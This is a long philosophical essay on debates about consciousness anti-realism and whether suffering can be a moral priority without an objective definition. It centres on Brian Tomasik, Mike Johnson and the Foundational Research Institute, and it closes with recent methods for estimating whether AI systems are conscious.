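Wei Dai's guess about the source of Tomasik's certainty suggests a less direct way FRI could have depended on Tomasik's view. He thought people who are unsure about anti-realism tend to be less certain of their values as a result, and so focus less on suffering. He didn't explain why, but possibly it's because someone who thinks qualia may be real has to allow for discoveries about them that would change what seems valuable. An anti-realist expects no such discoveries, and so has less reason to wait before settling on values.

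Tomasik denied that this was true of him. He said his priorities came from a visceral feeling that nothing else compares with extreme suffering, and that theoretical arguments "take a back seat". Another FRI researcher traced the same conviction to years of depression and the wish to spare others anything similar. Gloor said the hypothesis didn't fit the people he knew. Some of his colleagues had no firm view of consciousness, and a sizeable group of people, including Pearce, were confident both that qualia are real and that morality is about reducing suffering.

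People don't always know where their values come from, so the personal accounts can't settle the matter. Pearce's example shows that someone can reach FRI's priorities from realism, but it doesn't refute Wei Dai's claim, which was only about a tendency.

Tomasik's view of consciousness did influence which things he counted as suffering, even if it didn't make suffering his priority. In another exchange, a commenter called kokotajlod was surprised by the talk of visceral feelings, and would have expected theoretical arguments to make Tomasik care about suffering in fundamental physics. Tomasik explained that emotion made him care about suffering in the first place, and that he then used arguments to work out what "suffering" means. Learning more about the world and the philosophy of mind had changed his conception of suffering, and he had come to care a little about physics emotionally as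 well.

Gloor thought an attitude to *moral* anti-realism set FRI apart. Many effective altruists want humanity to have a long time to reflect on its values before committing to anything. Gloor said many people at FRI expected less from such reflection, though this view was far from a consensus. More time to reflect is worth a lot if there is much left to learn about what matters, but someone who already finds suffering-focused views very appealing may have better things to work on.

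Gloor would be "totally eager" to let such a process decide which computations count as suffering, provided that someone specified it in advance and it looked reassuring, because he wasn't confident in his own understanding of consciousness. He was more cautious about population ethics, which includes the question of whether creating happy people is good in itself. He had thought about it a lot, had strong intuitions, and saw his answers as part of who he was, so he would accept only a conservative process that was unlikely to end far from his current thinking. This is hard to reconcile with Wei Dai's hypothesis, at least in Gloor's case, since consciousness was supposed to be the source of his certainty, but he was less sure about it than about population ethics.

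Wei Dai replied that FRI's certainty and the low value it placed on reflection were what most put him off the group. He was highly uncertain about nearly every question in ethics and had nothing he wanted to lock in. He also worried that his values would drift, because he was constantly handing control to his future self with few safeguards. He wanted to find a process of reflection he could trust, and the more people who shared that goal, the more they could pool their efforts. He found it regrettable that people at FRI argued against it.

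Gloor conceded that valuing reflection is the more cooperative policy, and said he would even recommend it to newcomers if he felt more comfortable about where they would end up. But he objected that projects that are supposed to look good from almost every moral perspective often don't look great to someone who puts suffering first. This doesn't resolve Wei Dai's worry, because people who recommend reflection only when they expect to like the results aren't treating it as a way to find out whether they are wrong.

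Johnson then connected the exchange to his critique, writing that even if FRI locked in its concern for suffering, its values would drift whenever its definition of suffering did. Gloor's distinction is open to this objection, because a process that determines which computations count as suffering also determines what a commitment to reducing suffering requires. Tomasik's concern for physics is an example of such a change in definition. He would call it learning. A realist can also call a change of mind learning if it brings someone closer to the facts about what suffers, but Tomasik didn't think there were any such facts beyond the physical ones, so he needed another way to tell learning from drift.

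## Can suffering be a moral priority if it has no objective definition?

Johnson doubted that anyone could coherently make reducing suffering their first priority if people partly choose what the word "suffering" covers. He developed this doubt in three of his eight objections.

### Gnireffus

Johnson asked his readers to imagine a campaign against something called gnireffus, which is "suffering" spelled backwards. The campaigners say that gnireffus is the most terrible thing in the cosmos, and that everyone must help to prevent "g-risks", futures that contain huge amounts of it. They also say that what counts as gnireffus is rather subjective, and that nobody can objectively tell whether a physical system has it. Johnson admitted that the comparison was inexact, but he worried that FRI was in a similar position. His first objection goes roughly like this:

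1. FRI holds that suffering has no objective definition.
2. People can care about a thing only to the degree that they can define it objectively.
3. So FRI can't coherently care about suffering as much as it does. Its work relies on an everyday conviction that suffering is real, which its philosophy doesn't allow.

The first premise is fair to Tomasik, who in one respect went further than Johnson reported. In Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, he wrote that he tended to say minds matter if and only if they have conscious emotions, and then proposed defining "conscious emotion" as "physical operations that I care about morally". Under this definition, "I care about suffering" becomes nearly empty, because suffering is whatever he cares about. The commenter kbog made much the same complaint in the thread, saying that the view of some people at FRI amounted to "it's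 morally relevant suffering if I think it's morally relevant suffering". He suspected that a good functionalist theory could avoid this.

Tomasik didn't use all the freedom his definition gave him. He suggested starting from what happens in humans and other complex animals when they suffer, and generalising from there. He gave the example of a short computer program with a field called "Pleasure" set to "infinity". He wrote that whether this adds infinite pleasure to the world depends on whether you want to value the program that way, which he did not want to do.

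Everyone can give examples of suffering, such as passing a kidney stone, but not of gnireffus. If the campaigners explained that gnireffus is what happens in people with kidney stones and bad burns, and that they weren't sure about shrimp, most of us would understand their concern. Their campaign sounds absurd because the word has no clear cases, which is a much worse problem than having some unclear ones.

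The second premise is wrong about how people care about things. Doctors care about health, though they disagree about whether the ordinary decline of old age is an illness. Someone can be devoted to a friend without being able to say what separates friends from close colleagues. A precise definition also doesn't make people care. Physicists can define an electron exactly, but hardly anyone besides Tomasik cares what happens to one.

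Justice is a weaker example for FRI. People have risked their lives for it without an agreed definition, but two of them may also take opposite sides on inheritance tax, both in the name of justice. A doctor doesn't need a theory of health to treat the patient in front of her, but someone who wants to *minimise* illness across all possible organisms has to decide what counts as illness in each of them, and the total will depend on those decisions. Johnson's principle is therefore much more plausible as a claim about minimising something than about caring about it.

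David Pearce offered two historical examples in a debate with Tomasik on the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Anaesthesia was controversial for about fifteen years after surgeons began using it in the mid-nineteenth century, but then almost everyone accepted it without first agreeing on the nature of value. Similarly, nobody seriously wants to bring back smallpox. Pearce thinks the badness of agony is an objective fact, so he wasn't defending vague definitions. But his examples concern human patients, whose suffering nobody doubts, whereas Johnson was worried about simulations.

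### Tables and dandelions

Daniel replied to Johnson with Tomasik's comparison between suffering and tables. A rock used for picnics is a borderline table, but nobody thinks this makes talk of tables incoherent. Why should borderline cases be a problem for suffering? In the thread, kbog answered that borderline tables would be a problem if people had philosophical debates about them. They don't, presumably because little depends on whether something counts as a table.

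Johnson himself answered, citing Wittgenstein, that a word can lose its meaning when people use it too far outside its usual contexts. If "suffering" is only a node in the network of language, its meaning depends on its connections with other words and practices, such as crying out, comforting and calling a doctor. Yet FRI wanted to apply the word to artificial general intelligences, simulated brains and even characters in video games.

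Tomasik had conceded much of this in his essay. He asked whether a bird's nest is furniture, and whether the digital chairs in *The Sims* are. He then imagined training an image classifier to tell deciduous trees from evergreens and showing it a dandelion. He leaned toward "deciduous" because of the leaves, but felt uncomfortable about it. He thought we should feel the same discomfort when we extend the concept of consciousness from humans to other beings.

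Discomfort of this kind doesn't make a word meaningless. When ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, doctors and lawyers had to decide whether these patients were dead. The old concept didn't give them an answer, but they still knew what they were talking about, and people went on caring about death. Johnson is right about the weaker claim that, on Tomasik's view, somebody has to decide how to extend "suffering" to machines, and two groups could decide differently without either making a mistake.

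A realist can try to avoid deciding what counts as suffering by pointing to their own pain. Adriano Mannino, whom Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, said that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and that *this* is what he means by the word, whatever the algorithms may be. Tomasik replied that pointing works for electrons because they are all alike, but that a person's pain is a very complicated state, which states in other minds resemble only in some ways. Mannino's method works only if all pains share one feature that other states lack, and Tomasik didn't think they did.

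### Why care about a pain particle?

A friend asked Tomasik whether it wasn't completely arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. He agreed that it was, but didn't think realists were any better off. If there were a "pain particle" corresponding to the feeling of suffering, he asked, why care about that? He didn't think calling pain non-physical would help either. If the only non-physical thing in the world were the feeling of putting your foot into silly putty, he asked, would that be all you cared about?

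Pearce thinks agony is a special case because its badness is part of the experience. People can ask whether slavery is really bad, but someone in agony can't treat its badness as an open question. He extends this to other people's agony, arguing that anyone with full access to it would see that it is bad, so a psychopath who enjoys it is missing information.

Tomasik answered that this depends on how you connect the two brains. If you connect one person's suffering neurons to another's pleasure neurons, the second person will call the result good. Pearce could fairly object that the second person wouldn't then be feeling the first one's pain. Tomasik's other example, a psychopath who understands others well enough to predict their actions but isn't moved to help them, is harder to dismiss. Pearce insisted that such a person lacks an adequate theory of mind, which comes close to counting the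 wrong motives as a kind of ignorance.

Tomasik is probably right that a fact about who suffers wouldn't by itself make anyone care. This is a good reply to his friend, but it doesn't fully answer Johnson's objection that FRI's concern had no fixed target. A pain particle would at least provide one, since someone who already cared about suffering could count the particles.

### If felt experience is an illusion

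The philosopher Kammerer later took up a related problem in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019). He asked what illusionists should say about value, given that they think felt experience only seems to exist. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, among others, for their comments. Shulman had earlier changed his friend Tomasik's mind about consciousness.

In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) defended his 2022 conclusion that conscious feeling probably has no special moral importance. If he is right, a felt pain does not matter much more than a very similar state without the feeling. His argument assumes that minds are physical and that introspection misdescribes experience, for example by making it seem non-physical.

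One of Kammerer's arguments resembles Johnson's. If introspection misdescribes experience, "consciousness" must refer to whatever brain processes normally prompt us to use the concept. Suppose that in humans these processes broadcast information to many parts of the brain and are also patterns of activity in the frontal cortex. A machine might have the broadcasting but no cortex, and no fact would settle whether it was conscious. Kammerer expects such cases to be common among animals and machines, and he thinks consciousness is therefore too often indeterminate to have the moral role people give it.

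Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replied that physicalists have to accept only moderate indeterminacy, which does no harm. According to Kammerer, Dung thinks our concept of consciousness includes conditions that help fix what it refers to. One is that a system isn't conscious if it only looks up stored responses in a table. Another is that consciousness is usually either present or absent.

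Kammerer answered with a story about identical twins who avoid being seen together and both introduce themselves as Bob. Someone who keeps meeting them is sure that Bob is one person, but that certainty doesn't make "Bob" the name of just one twin. Our other intuitions about consciousness conflict with each other. Many people doubt that the population of a country could become conscious by acting out the workings of a brain, which suggests that brain tissue matters. Many also think they would stay conscious if silicon parts gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that brain tissue doesn't matter.

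Tomasik would agree with Kammerer about the indeterminacy, but he would reject the premise, which both philosophers accept, that consciousness can't be morally significant if it is indeterminate in many cases. The premise closely resembles Johnson's principle about caring and defining, and has the same weakness. Widespread indeterminacy would make it hard to rank futures by how much suffering they contain, but it wouldn't make a burned child's pain unimportant, and Kammerer doesn't say that it would.

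We seem to know by introspection, with unusual certainty, that pain is bad. Kammerer's other argument is that if introspection misleads us about experience in other ways, we should trust it less here too. Dung pointed out that introspection is reliable about some things, such as telling pain from the smell of hot chocolate, and that we can judge pain to be bad without assuming that it is non-physical. Kammerer replied that extreme certainty is easy to damage. Finding a mistake in the Bible should trouble someone who thinks it is infallible much more than someone who thinks it contains some history. He admitted that he couldn't say how much this weakens our reasons for thinking that felt pain is special.

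This is a bigger problem for Pearce than for Tomasik. Pearce thinks agony shows us an objective fact about value, so he needs introspection to be trustworthy. Tomasik doesn't claim to have detected any such fact. He described himself on the podcast as an emotivist, someone who thinks moral statements express feelings. His feelings could still fade if they depended on a mistake, as fear of a figure in the dark fades when it turns out to be a coat, but he said they hadn't faded when he learned how pain works.

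Illusionists can still put suffering first because, as *Defending Sentientism* points out, philosophers such as Frankish and Dennett don't deny that suffering exists. If Kammerer is right, though, a group that cares about pain should probably care almost as much about similar states that lack the feeling, and it may need to consider more minds than it thought.

### Élan vital, electromagnetism and jade

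Johnson's fourth objection is that Tomasik may have misjudged what sort of thing consciousness is:

1. When people have mistaken an abstraction for a thing, investigators have been able to break it down into clearer parts, as biologists did with élan vital.
2. Attempts to break down consciousness have left people more confused about moral value.
3. So consciousness may be a real thing and not an abstraction.

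Johnson claimed only that the confusion was consistent with this conclusion. As evidence, he said that the longer he studied functionalism, the less certain he became of anything about moral value, and that he saw the same thing happening in Tomasik's essays and Muehlhauser's report.

But biologists never had to decide how much metabolism matters morally. In 2018 Tomasik was still unsure how to weigh brains of different complexity, and how far consciousness depends on thoughts about one's own mental states. He called this moral uncertainty. If value depends partly on which mental processes we choose to care about, then analyzing the mind in more detail should give us more such choices to make. Tomasik's growing uncertainty is about what we would expect if he were right, so it is at most weak evidence against him. Johnson also thought that mistaking an abstraction for a thing causes deep confusion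 just as surely as the opposite mistake does. On that assumption, we can't tell from someone's confusion which mistake they have made.

To help with this, he asked for a historical study comparing abstractions that scientists abandoned, like élan vital, with scattered phenomena that turned out to belong together, like electricity and magnetism. Those two looked like separate subjects until Hans Christian Ørsted noticed in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Michael Faraday then produced a current with a moving magnet, and in the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found equations that covered both.

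A scientist in 1800 could not have predicted, just from how confused people were, that common laws would explain magnetic phenomena and that élan vital would be abandoned. Physicists had to find those laws, and biologists had to explain life without a vital force. Past cases may suggest what to look for, but someone still has to do the corresponding work on consciousness.

A third possibility is that "suffering" covers several states, each of them real. Tomasik mentions jade, an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The name covers two minerals that look alike, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers still sell jade, even though it turned out not to be a single substance.

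Johnson himself made a similar point about armchair arguments. He wrote that people in the Middle Ages could have argued endlessly about whether a proper system of alchemy was possible, and that the best way to prove it was to invent chemistry. By this standard, the fourth objection is a reason to look for exact laws of experience, but it is not evidence that such laws exist.

In the comments on Johnson's critique, AlexMennen objected to seeking a precise definition too soon. He thought the test of such a definition is how well it extends our preferences from clear cases to unclear ones. He argued that any precise definition proposed before philosophers have made much more progress will probably fail that test badly, so FRI needed to stay vague to avoid serious mistakes. One of his examples was integrated information theory, which measures how conscious a system is by a number called Φ (phi).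 A large enough regular grid of transistors can have an arbitrarily high Φ, so anyone who defined consciousness by Φ would have to call some such grid more conscious than any person.

Johnson agreed that a good theory should extend our preferences from clear cases, but he didn't think anyone could reach one by assuming that qualia are intrinsically vague. He called FRI's functionalism "essentially nothing but an assertion of this vagueness". AlexMennen replied that this would make functionalism insufficient to answer many interesting questions, but not wrong.

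His advice is sensible, and a realist could take it. Doctors treated fevers for centuries before they knew about bacteria, and premature theories of fever often led them to harm patients. But Tomasik thought that the definition of suffering would still be partly up to us even once we knew everything about the brain, and an argument for waiting doesn't support that claim.

### A justification for anything

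Johnson's eighth objection concerns three ideas that he found throughout FRI's research:

1. Suffering is what is bad.
2. It is critically important to eliminate badness from the universe.
3. Suffering has no objective definition, so each of us must define it for ourselves.

He thought any two of these were acceptable together, but that all three could justify anything, since a person could choose a definition to suit whatever they wanted to do. He added that FRI had always been thoughtful and cooperative, and that singling it out as risky was unfair.

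Not everyone at FRI held the first idea in this form. The researcher who traced a concern for suffering to years of depression would have much preferred a universe full of blissful minds to a dead one, but wanted to help those in terrible pain before creating new minds. The word "anything" in the third idea exaggerates Tomasik's view, because he thought some definitions were plainly worse than others. His view still allows electrons to count morally, and someone who gave them enough weight could justify policies that would appal nearly everyone else.

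Other people could also exploit a loose definition of suffering. In the comments, Johnson suggested that a good deal of ethical and perhaps political dysfunction comes from caring about abstractions that can't suffer, such as corporations, though he wasn't sure how strongly he would stand behind this. RomeoStevens, another commenter, added that an agent that minimised s-risks would be "trivially exploitable", presumably meaning that anyone could make demands on it by presenting something as a victim.

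But Johnson was wrong to think that the first two ideas are safe without the third. Pearce pointed out on the Future of Life Institute podcast that if minimising suffering overrides everything else, the quickest way is to sterilise the planet, which he said is now technically feasible. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness equal weight, likewise seem to have a duty to launch a "utilitronium shockwave", which would spread through space turning matter and energy into whatever form produces the most bliss. Neither plan requires a vague definition of suffering or happiness, and an exact definition of happiness would make the second plan easier to carry out.

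Neither Pearce nor Tomasik wanted to sterilise the planet. Pearce preferred to work with people who love life and to use biotechnology to phase out suffering. Tomasik said that an attempt at sterilisation would almost certainly fail and would turn people against the cause. Someone could accept these practical reasons with any view of consciousness. Tomasik also admitted that if he controlled the world, he would want an AI to follow his values rather than humanity's. For the sake of cooperation, he would settle for Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI works out what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought faster. He expected politics and economic power to mostly decide the outcome anyway.

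Realism would change the danger Johnson described but not remove it. Suppose scientists had an accepted theory of suffering and an instrument to measure it. A fanatic could no longer choose a convenient definition, but the people in charge of the theory would have great authority and could dismiss anyone who disagreed as mistaken. If the instrument wrongly gave an animal or machine a reading of zero, the owners of that animal or machine could mistreat it with a clear conscience. A realist could at least say the reading was false and look for evidence against the theory, which is an advantage over anti-realism if outsiders can test the theory.

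Pearce also worried that his claims about the nature of reality were "some kind of disguised autobiography", because pain had been more prominent in his life than pleasure. A realist who makes this mistake will present a personal preference as a discovery, which others may find harder to dispute.

Tomasik relied on his own sympathy to guard against bad theories. He said that if the moral truth turned out to be that he should torture as many squirrels as possible, he would ignore it. He was talking about theories of morality, but someone with his attitude could also reject a theory of consciousness that implied they should disregard squirrels. This attitude would not protect creatures that nobody sympathised with, which could easily include the first digital minds.

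## Can disagreements about which minds suffer be settled without a fact of the matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Tomasik that consciousness is a matter of computation. But Tomasik thinks animals suffer on an enormous scale, while Yudkowsky is confident that even chickens feel nothing. Johnson used their disagreement to illustrate his second objection, "intuition duels". He argued that a theory of consciousness should settle such disputes in a principled way, and that it fails to do so if people who share it can still reach opposite conclusions about an animal.

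Johnson regarded monkeys and dogs as the easy cases. A theory that fails on those is unlikely to work for an alien, or for an emulated brain that can't tell anyone how it feels. In 2017 he thought effective altruists could tolerate the disagreement for a while, because their movement was growing, which made people prefer to ignore differences, and because nobody that he knew of was yet making artificial beings that might suffer in silence. He suggested that FRI hold "war games" in which one side argued that some future machine was suffering and the other denied it.

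### What Tomasik and Yudkowsky disagree about

The blog post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness* quotes Yudkowsky's view that, to be conscious, a mind must contain a model of itself good enough that there is someone for things to happen to. Once it has that model, even a very simple process running on top of it can feel like something. He would hate to see anyone hurt a newborn baby, but only because of what it might do to the later person, and he would be as shocked to find the baby sentient as to find fairies in the garden. He also takes seriously the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

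Tomasik (2014) called this last idea the main plausible rival to his own view, but argued against it. He borrowed a comparison from the writer Susan Blackmore. The fridge light is on whenever you open the door, just as the answer is yes whenever you ask yourself whether you are conscious. Self-reflection might be necessary only to check that you are.

Tomasik also doubted that anyone could say what counts as self-reflection. He described a few lines of code that print the question "Does it feel like something to see red?" and then compute a yes or no with a crude function that inspects the program itself. If that isn't enough, it is unclear how much more is needed. Similarly, when neuroscientists watch a fish's brain in a scanner, their own brains receive information about the fish's mental processing and reflect on it. Few people would say that the fish, or the fish together with the scientists,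 becomes conscious as a result, but it is hard to say why the information should have to travel along nerves rather than through a scanner to count.

Carl Shulman's objection, which Tomasik quotes, seems more likely to persuade Yudkowsky, because it starts from something Yudkowsky may already care about. In Shulman's example, sleeping in a particular place gives you strong pleasure that you never notice, but you still come to want very much to sleep there. Shulman wouldn't call that desire a mistake just because you didn't notice the pleasure, and if unnoticed pleasure can matter in a person, then it can also matter in a chicken.

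Some of this dispute is about facts. Biologists can investigate whether chickens model themselves, and what happens in a human brain when someone says that red has an indescribable redness. Nate, a commenter on the blog post, thought Yudkowsky's confidence came from working on the second question. That work involves listing everything people say about consciousness, trying to work out what program would say the same things for the same reasons, and then looking for signs of that program in other animals. Someone who has seen the gears inside a watch can be sure how it works, even if other people believe spirits move it. But Nate was reconstructing Yudkowsky's thinking himself, and other people would have to inspect the program before it could settle anything for them.

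Even then, Tomasik could accept the whole explanation and still care about the chicken. A program that explains why humans talk about experience doesn't show that only creatures with such a program have experiences that matter. Nate conceded something similar when he said that not everything with qualia has to make the claims humans make.

Johnson's example also has a problem, because his objection was about people who agree that *no fact* settles what suffers, and Yudkowsky doesn't seem to be one of them. A person can be shocked to find that a baby is sentient only if there is a fact to find. On Nate's account, Yudkowsky thinks the word "consciousness" can still be used as the name of a particular algorithm, which chickens don't run. He and Tomasik both believe that consciousness is computation, but only Tomasik believes that its boundary is partly up to us. Their disagreement shows that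 computationalism alone doesn't determine which computations are conscious, but it is much weaker evidence about whether two anti-realists could come to agree.

### What should a theory of mind do?

The commenter kbog told Johnson that he was asking too much, since panpsychism, physicalism and dualism don't settle which creatures are conscious either. One dualist may think dogs have souls and another may not. In kbog's view, a theory of mind mostly provides a basis for empirical work, which is at least 70% of the job. Johnson answered that the theoretical and empirical work may be hard to separate.

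The 70% is a guess, but kbog is right that most of what we need to know about chickens will come from studying chickens. Tomasik and Yudkowsky could read all the same studies and still disagree about the rest. If realism is true, one of them must be wrong, which gives them a reason to keep looking but doesn't tell them where to look. Two realists who disagree about a crab can argue from intuition for as long as two anti-realists can. To meet Johnson's demand, a realist also needs a method that both sides would trust, and whether realists have one depends on the particular theory.

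Sotala asked whether Johnson was conflating functionalism with the denial that suffering can be defined, since a functionalist could give exact criteria for suffering. To invent an example, a creature might count as suffering whenever an alarm signal takes over its planning and it can't switch the signal off. Yudkowsky's view is a rough theory of this sort.

Johnson replied that suffering would first have to be a "natural kind", a category that exists in nature whether or not anyone draws it, before it could be defined precisely. But precision doesn't require this, since engineers can say exactly what a thermostat does and thermostats aren't a natural kind. Anyone can write down an exact functional definition of suffering, including one that excludes the animals they eat. Johnson's real complaint was that functionalism gives no reason to prefer one exact definition to another. Sotala had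 no such reason to offer, and said that if he knew what a better theory looked like, he would be busy writing a paper about it.

Functionalism and vagueness are separate claims, as Sotala said, but a functionalist who wants to avoid vagueness still has to defend a particular function. Tomasik saw less need to defend one. He told Sotala that functionalism left many "free parameters", and he was content to set them according to what he cared about.

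### Does agreement need a truth to agree on?

When Johnson asked on Facebook what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik drew his comparison with justice and also named a standard: "consilience among our feelings of empathy, principles of non-discrimination, understandings of cognitive science". By this standard, a definition improves as the feelings, principles and science become more consistent with one another. For example, someone who sympathizes with dogs but not fish might notice that they ignore fish mainly because fish don't scream, which seems a poor reason. They might then read about what happens in an injured fish's brain and come to feel some sympathy for fish.

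Johnson's third objection is that Tomasik relies on the kind of truth he rejects. Johnson took him to be hoping that brain science would slowly converge on accurate views of suffering, which would require objective facts about suffering.

In his answer, Tomasik described how one person's reasons can fit together. He didn't mention convergence, and two people might each achieve a perfect fit and still disagree. Even if he did hope for general agreement, scientists reach it in more than one way, and one way is for very different methods to give similar results. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed about a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas. They were based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water and the blue of the sky, and they nearly matched. That match is hard to explain unless molecules exist.

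Astronomers reached agreement about Pluto differently. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, a distant body about the same size, and had to choose between adding planets and demoting Pluto. In 2006 they voted to demote it. Nobody had been wrong about Pluto's size or orbit, and no observation could have shown that it wasn't a planet. The vote still wasn't arbitrary, because a definition that included every icy body beyond Neptune would have been inconvenient.

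On Tomasik's view, agreement about which animals suffer would be partly like Perrin's case and partly like the vote on Pluto. Scientists would converge on what happens in a fish, and people would then agree on how to use the word "suffer". Their shared psychology would help, since most people feel sympathy for much the same things. Johnson is right that something has to lead people to agree, but it could be facts about *us*, with no further fact about the fish.

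But this kind of agreement is worth less than Perrin's. Sympathy varies between people, and a manufacturer can make people sympathize with a toy by giving it big eyes. If a whole society agreed that fish don't suffer, Tomasik could argue that its members were ignorant about fish brains or inconsistent. If they answered both objections, he could only say that he cared about fish and they didn't.

A long exchange between Tomasik and Sören in the 2017 thread served as a small trial of Tomasik's method. They discussed simple learning programs that choose actions to earn numerical rewards. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change such a program's behavior, provided that the program can't change how long it runs. This raises the question of what would make its life good rather than bad.

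Sören put this to his supervisor, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, and came back with an idea from Dayan's work on how vigorously animals act. It concerns an agent in a room that must press a stiff lever to get outside, where it earns an average reward of *ρ* per second. If the press lasts *T* seconds, it takes 1/*T* in effort, and the agent misses *ρT* in reward. The sum, 1/*T* + *ρT*, is smallest when *T* = 1/√*ρ*. The agent should therefore press faster when the reward outside is higher, and it has no reason to press if *ρ* is zero or less. Perhaps the point at which it stops pressing is the zero point of its welfare.

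Tomasik didn't think disagreements about which minds suffer could be settled without a fact of the matter. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is suffering. Someone may eat ice cream unusually fast after a breakup because each spoonful makes them slightly less miserable. An agent might stay in a room because there is a party inside, or because the room is cold but it is colder outside. Both kinds of behaviour can be reproduced with rewards that are all positive or all negative.

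On reflection Dayan agreed that vigour wasn't what Sören wanted, and suggested the "temporal difference error". When an agent moves from one situation to the next, this is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is the reward it gets, *V* is how much future reward it expects from a situation, and *γ* discounts what comes later. It is positive when things go better than expected. Tomasik knew of a paper that defined happiness this way, but the same paper distinguished happiness from pleasure, and he thought pleasure mattered more.

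The two men did more than trade intuitions, since Sören gave up a proposal for good reasons and both learned something. But they never settled whether a simple agent's life was good or bad. Tomasik observed that most people can agree about a person at a party, but he saw no principled way to get them to agree about a program that merely reproduces the partygoer's behaviour. Johnson could fairly have cited that remark, since he expected trouble with programs in particular. But he would have needed some way to tell which of these quantities goes with feeling, and he could not have found out by asking the program.

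### Is "Is it conscious?" a complete question?

Wei Dai, who thought Tomasik's case for anti-realism was weak, wanted a solution to the problem of consciousness to include a language, perhaps a formal one, for describing experiences, and a method for predicting them from a physical description of a system. He would also accept a plan for developing these, or an explanation of why nobody ever could. He wanted a solution to the problem of value to explain why some experiences are good and others bad, in a form that would extend to any kind of mind, but he would also accept an argument that this is impossible.

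These demands are close to Johnson's, but an anti-realist has a possible answer to them. Tomasik can say that he has explained why no such method will ever be found, because once someone has described the system there is nothing left to predict. Wei Dai didn't think Tomasik had explained this. He thought philosophical arguments in general were far from conclusive and that many possible positions remained unexplored, so he would have been hard to convince.

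Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, offers an explanation of the kind Wei Dai asked for. It goes roughly like this:

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be a creature, are imprecise. Someone who knew everything about every possible being still couldn't use them to sort the conscious from the rest.
2. When people ask "Is this computer program conscious?", they assume that there is a precise answer.
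3. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge could say which things have it, and to what extent.
4. So the property that people are asking about doesn't exist.

Anthis compares defining consciousness by example to showing someone a page of shapes, pointing at one and calling it a "baltad". Nobody could then pick out the other baltads. More examples would let people guess at a rule, but only if the word has one. Anthis allows that you can point to your own experience, and perhaps be certain of it, but denies that this tells you how to apply the word "conscious" to a virus, a program or even another person. On this view, a claim that some program has a 10% chance of being conscious is incoherent until someone defines the word.

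By the standard in step 3, baldness and mountains don't exist either. Anthis accepts this, and adds that they exist in the looser, everyday sense. The gold example is a bigger difficulty. Anthis says people could answer whether something was gold only after they had decided what gold was. But a Roman who bought pyrite as gold had surely made a mistake already, many centuries before anyone could count protons, because the samples Romans called gold happened to share a nature that pyrite lacks. A realist thinks experiences also share a nature, so pointing at a few is enough to establish what "consciousness" refers to. The lack of a precise definition doesn't refute this view, because "gold" once lacked one too.

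Anthis wanted an argument that didn't rest on intuitions, but later concedes that it depends on whether one accepts the intuition that consciousness exists as a property. Tomasik and his critics already disagreed about that. The paper also separates the question of what mental capacities an entity has from the question of which ones we want to count as consciousness. Tomasik had made the same distinction about insects, and it is the paper's most useful point for Johnson's test case. Most of Tomasik's quarrel with Yudkowsky could continue even after biologists had completely answered the first question.

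### Scoring machines

Johnson thought disagreement about definitions would matter once people might be making artificial minds that suffer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now employ researchers to study whether AI systems are conscious, according to *The state of AI consciousness research*, a 2026 survey. One common method is to take several scientific theories of consciousness, list the properties that each requires, and check a system against the list. For example, one theory requires a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues listed fourteen such properties and concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, though one that met many of the criteria looked feasible. They reached the same conclusion in 2026.

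The list produces a profile, which someone still has to interpret. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) turned such a profile into a probability of consciousness. They began with 13 "stances", which range from established theories to the informal idea that a thing is conscious if it seems like a person when you interact with it. Experts estimated how likely a system was to have each of 206 indicators, such as representing itself differently from other things. These estimates raised or lowered the probability of consciousness within each stance, and the team then combined the stances' probabilities in a weighted average. The weights came from a pilot survey, for which the team approached about 30 experts on the mind.

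The model counted the evidence as strongly in favour of consciousness in chickens, and as against it in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. It might seem that this settles the matter between Tomasik and Yudkowsky. But consider a much simpler version with two stances and some invented numbers. If consciousness requires self-reflection, let the chance that a chicken is conscious be 0.02. If unnoticed pleasures and pains are enough, let it be 0.95. With equal weights the answer is

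0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.485.

If the self-reflection stance gets a weight of 0.9, the answer falls to 0.113. Yudkowsky would object to the weights in the first sum, and no fact about chickens could prove them right.

For a realist, the weights are the probabilities that each stance is true, and better experiments should eventually shift them. An anti-realist like Anthis can't read them that way, because on that view there is no fact for 0.485 to be the probability of. Tomasik, who already gave competing moral theories shares of a vote, could still use the arithmetic by treating the weights as votes on what to care about. The result would be a compromise, which people would change by changing their minds about what matters.

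Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September, show how much depends on such weights. They sort theories by the level of description each treats as critical. Depending on the theory, a system might need only the right behaviour, the right computations, or the right pattern of physical causes inside it, or it might have to be something like a living organism, or an organism engaged with its surroundings. The probability for current language models ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions about the critical level and about how to read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues present this range as a test of how sensitive the method is, not as a finding about the models. They hope people will at least know exactly what they disagree about.

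They also say that one can do all this without settling what consciousness is, and the method suits dualists and most physicalists equally well. Its one assumption is that there is a discoverable mapping from how a system is organised to what it experiences. Tomasik thought that any such mapping was partly for us to choose. So the framework avoids many old arguments in metaphysics, but it still depends on a point that Tomasik and Johnson disagreed about.

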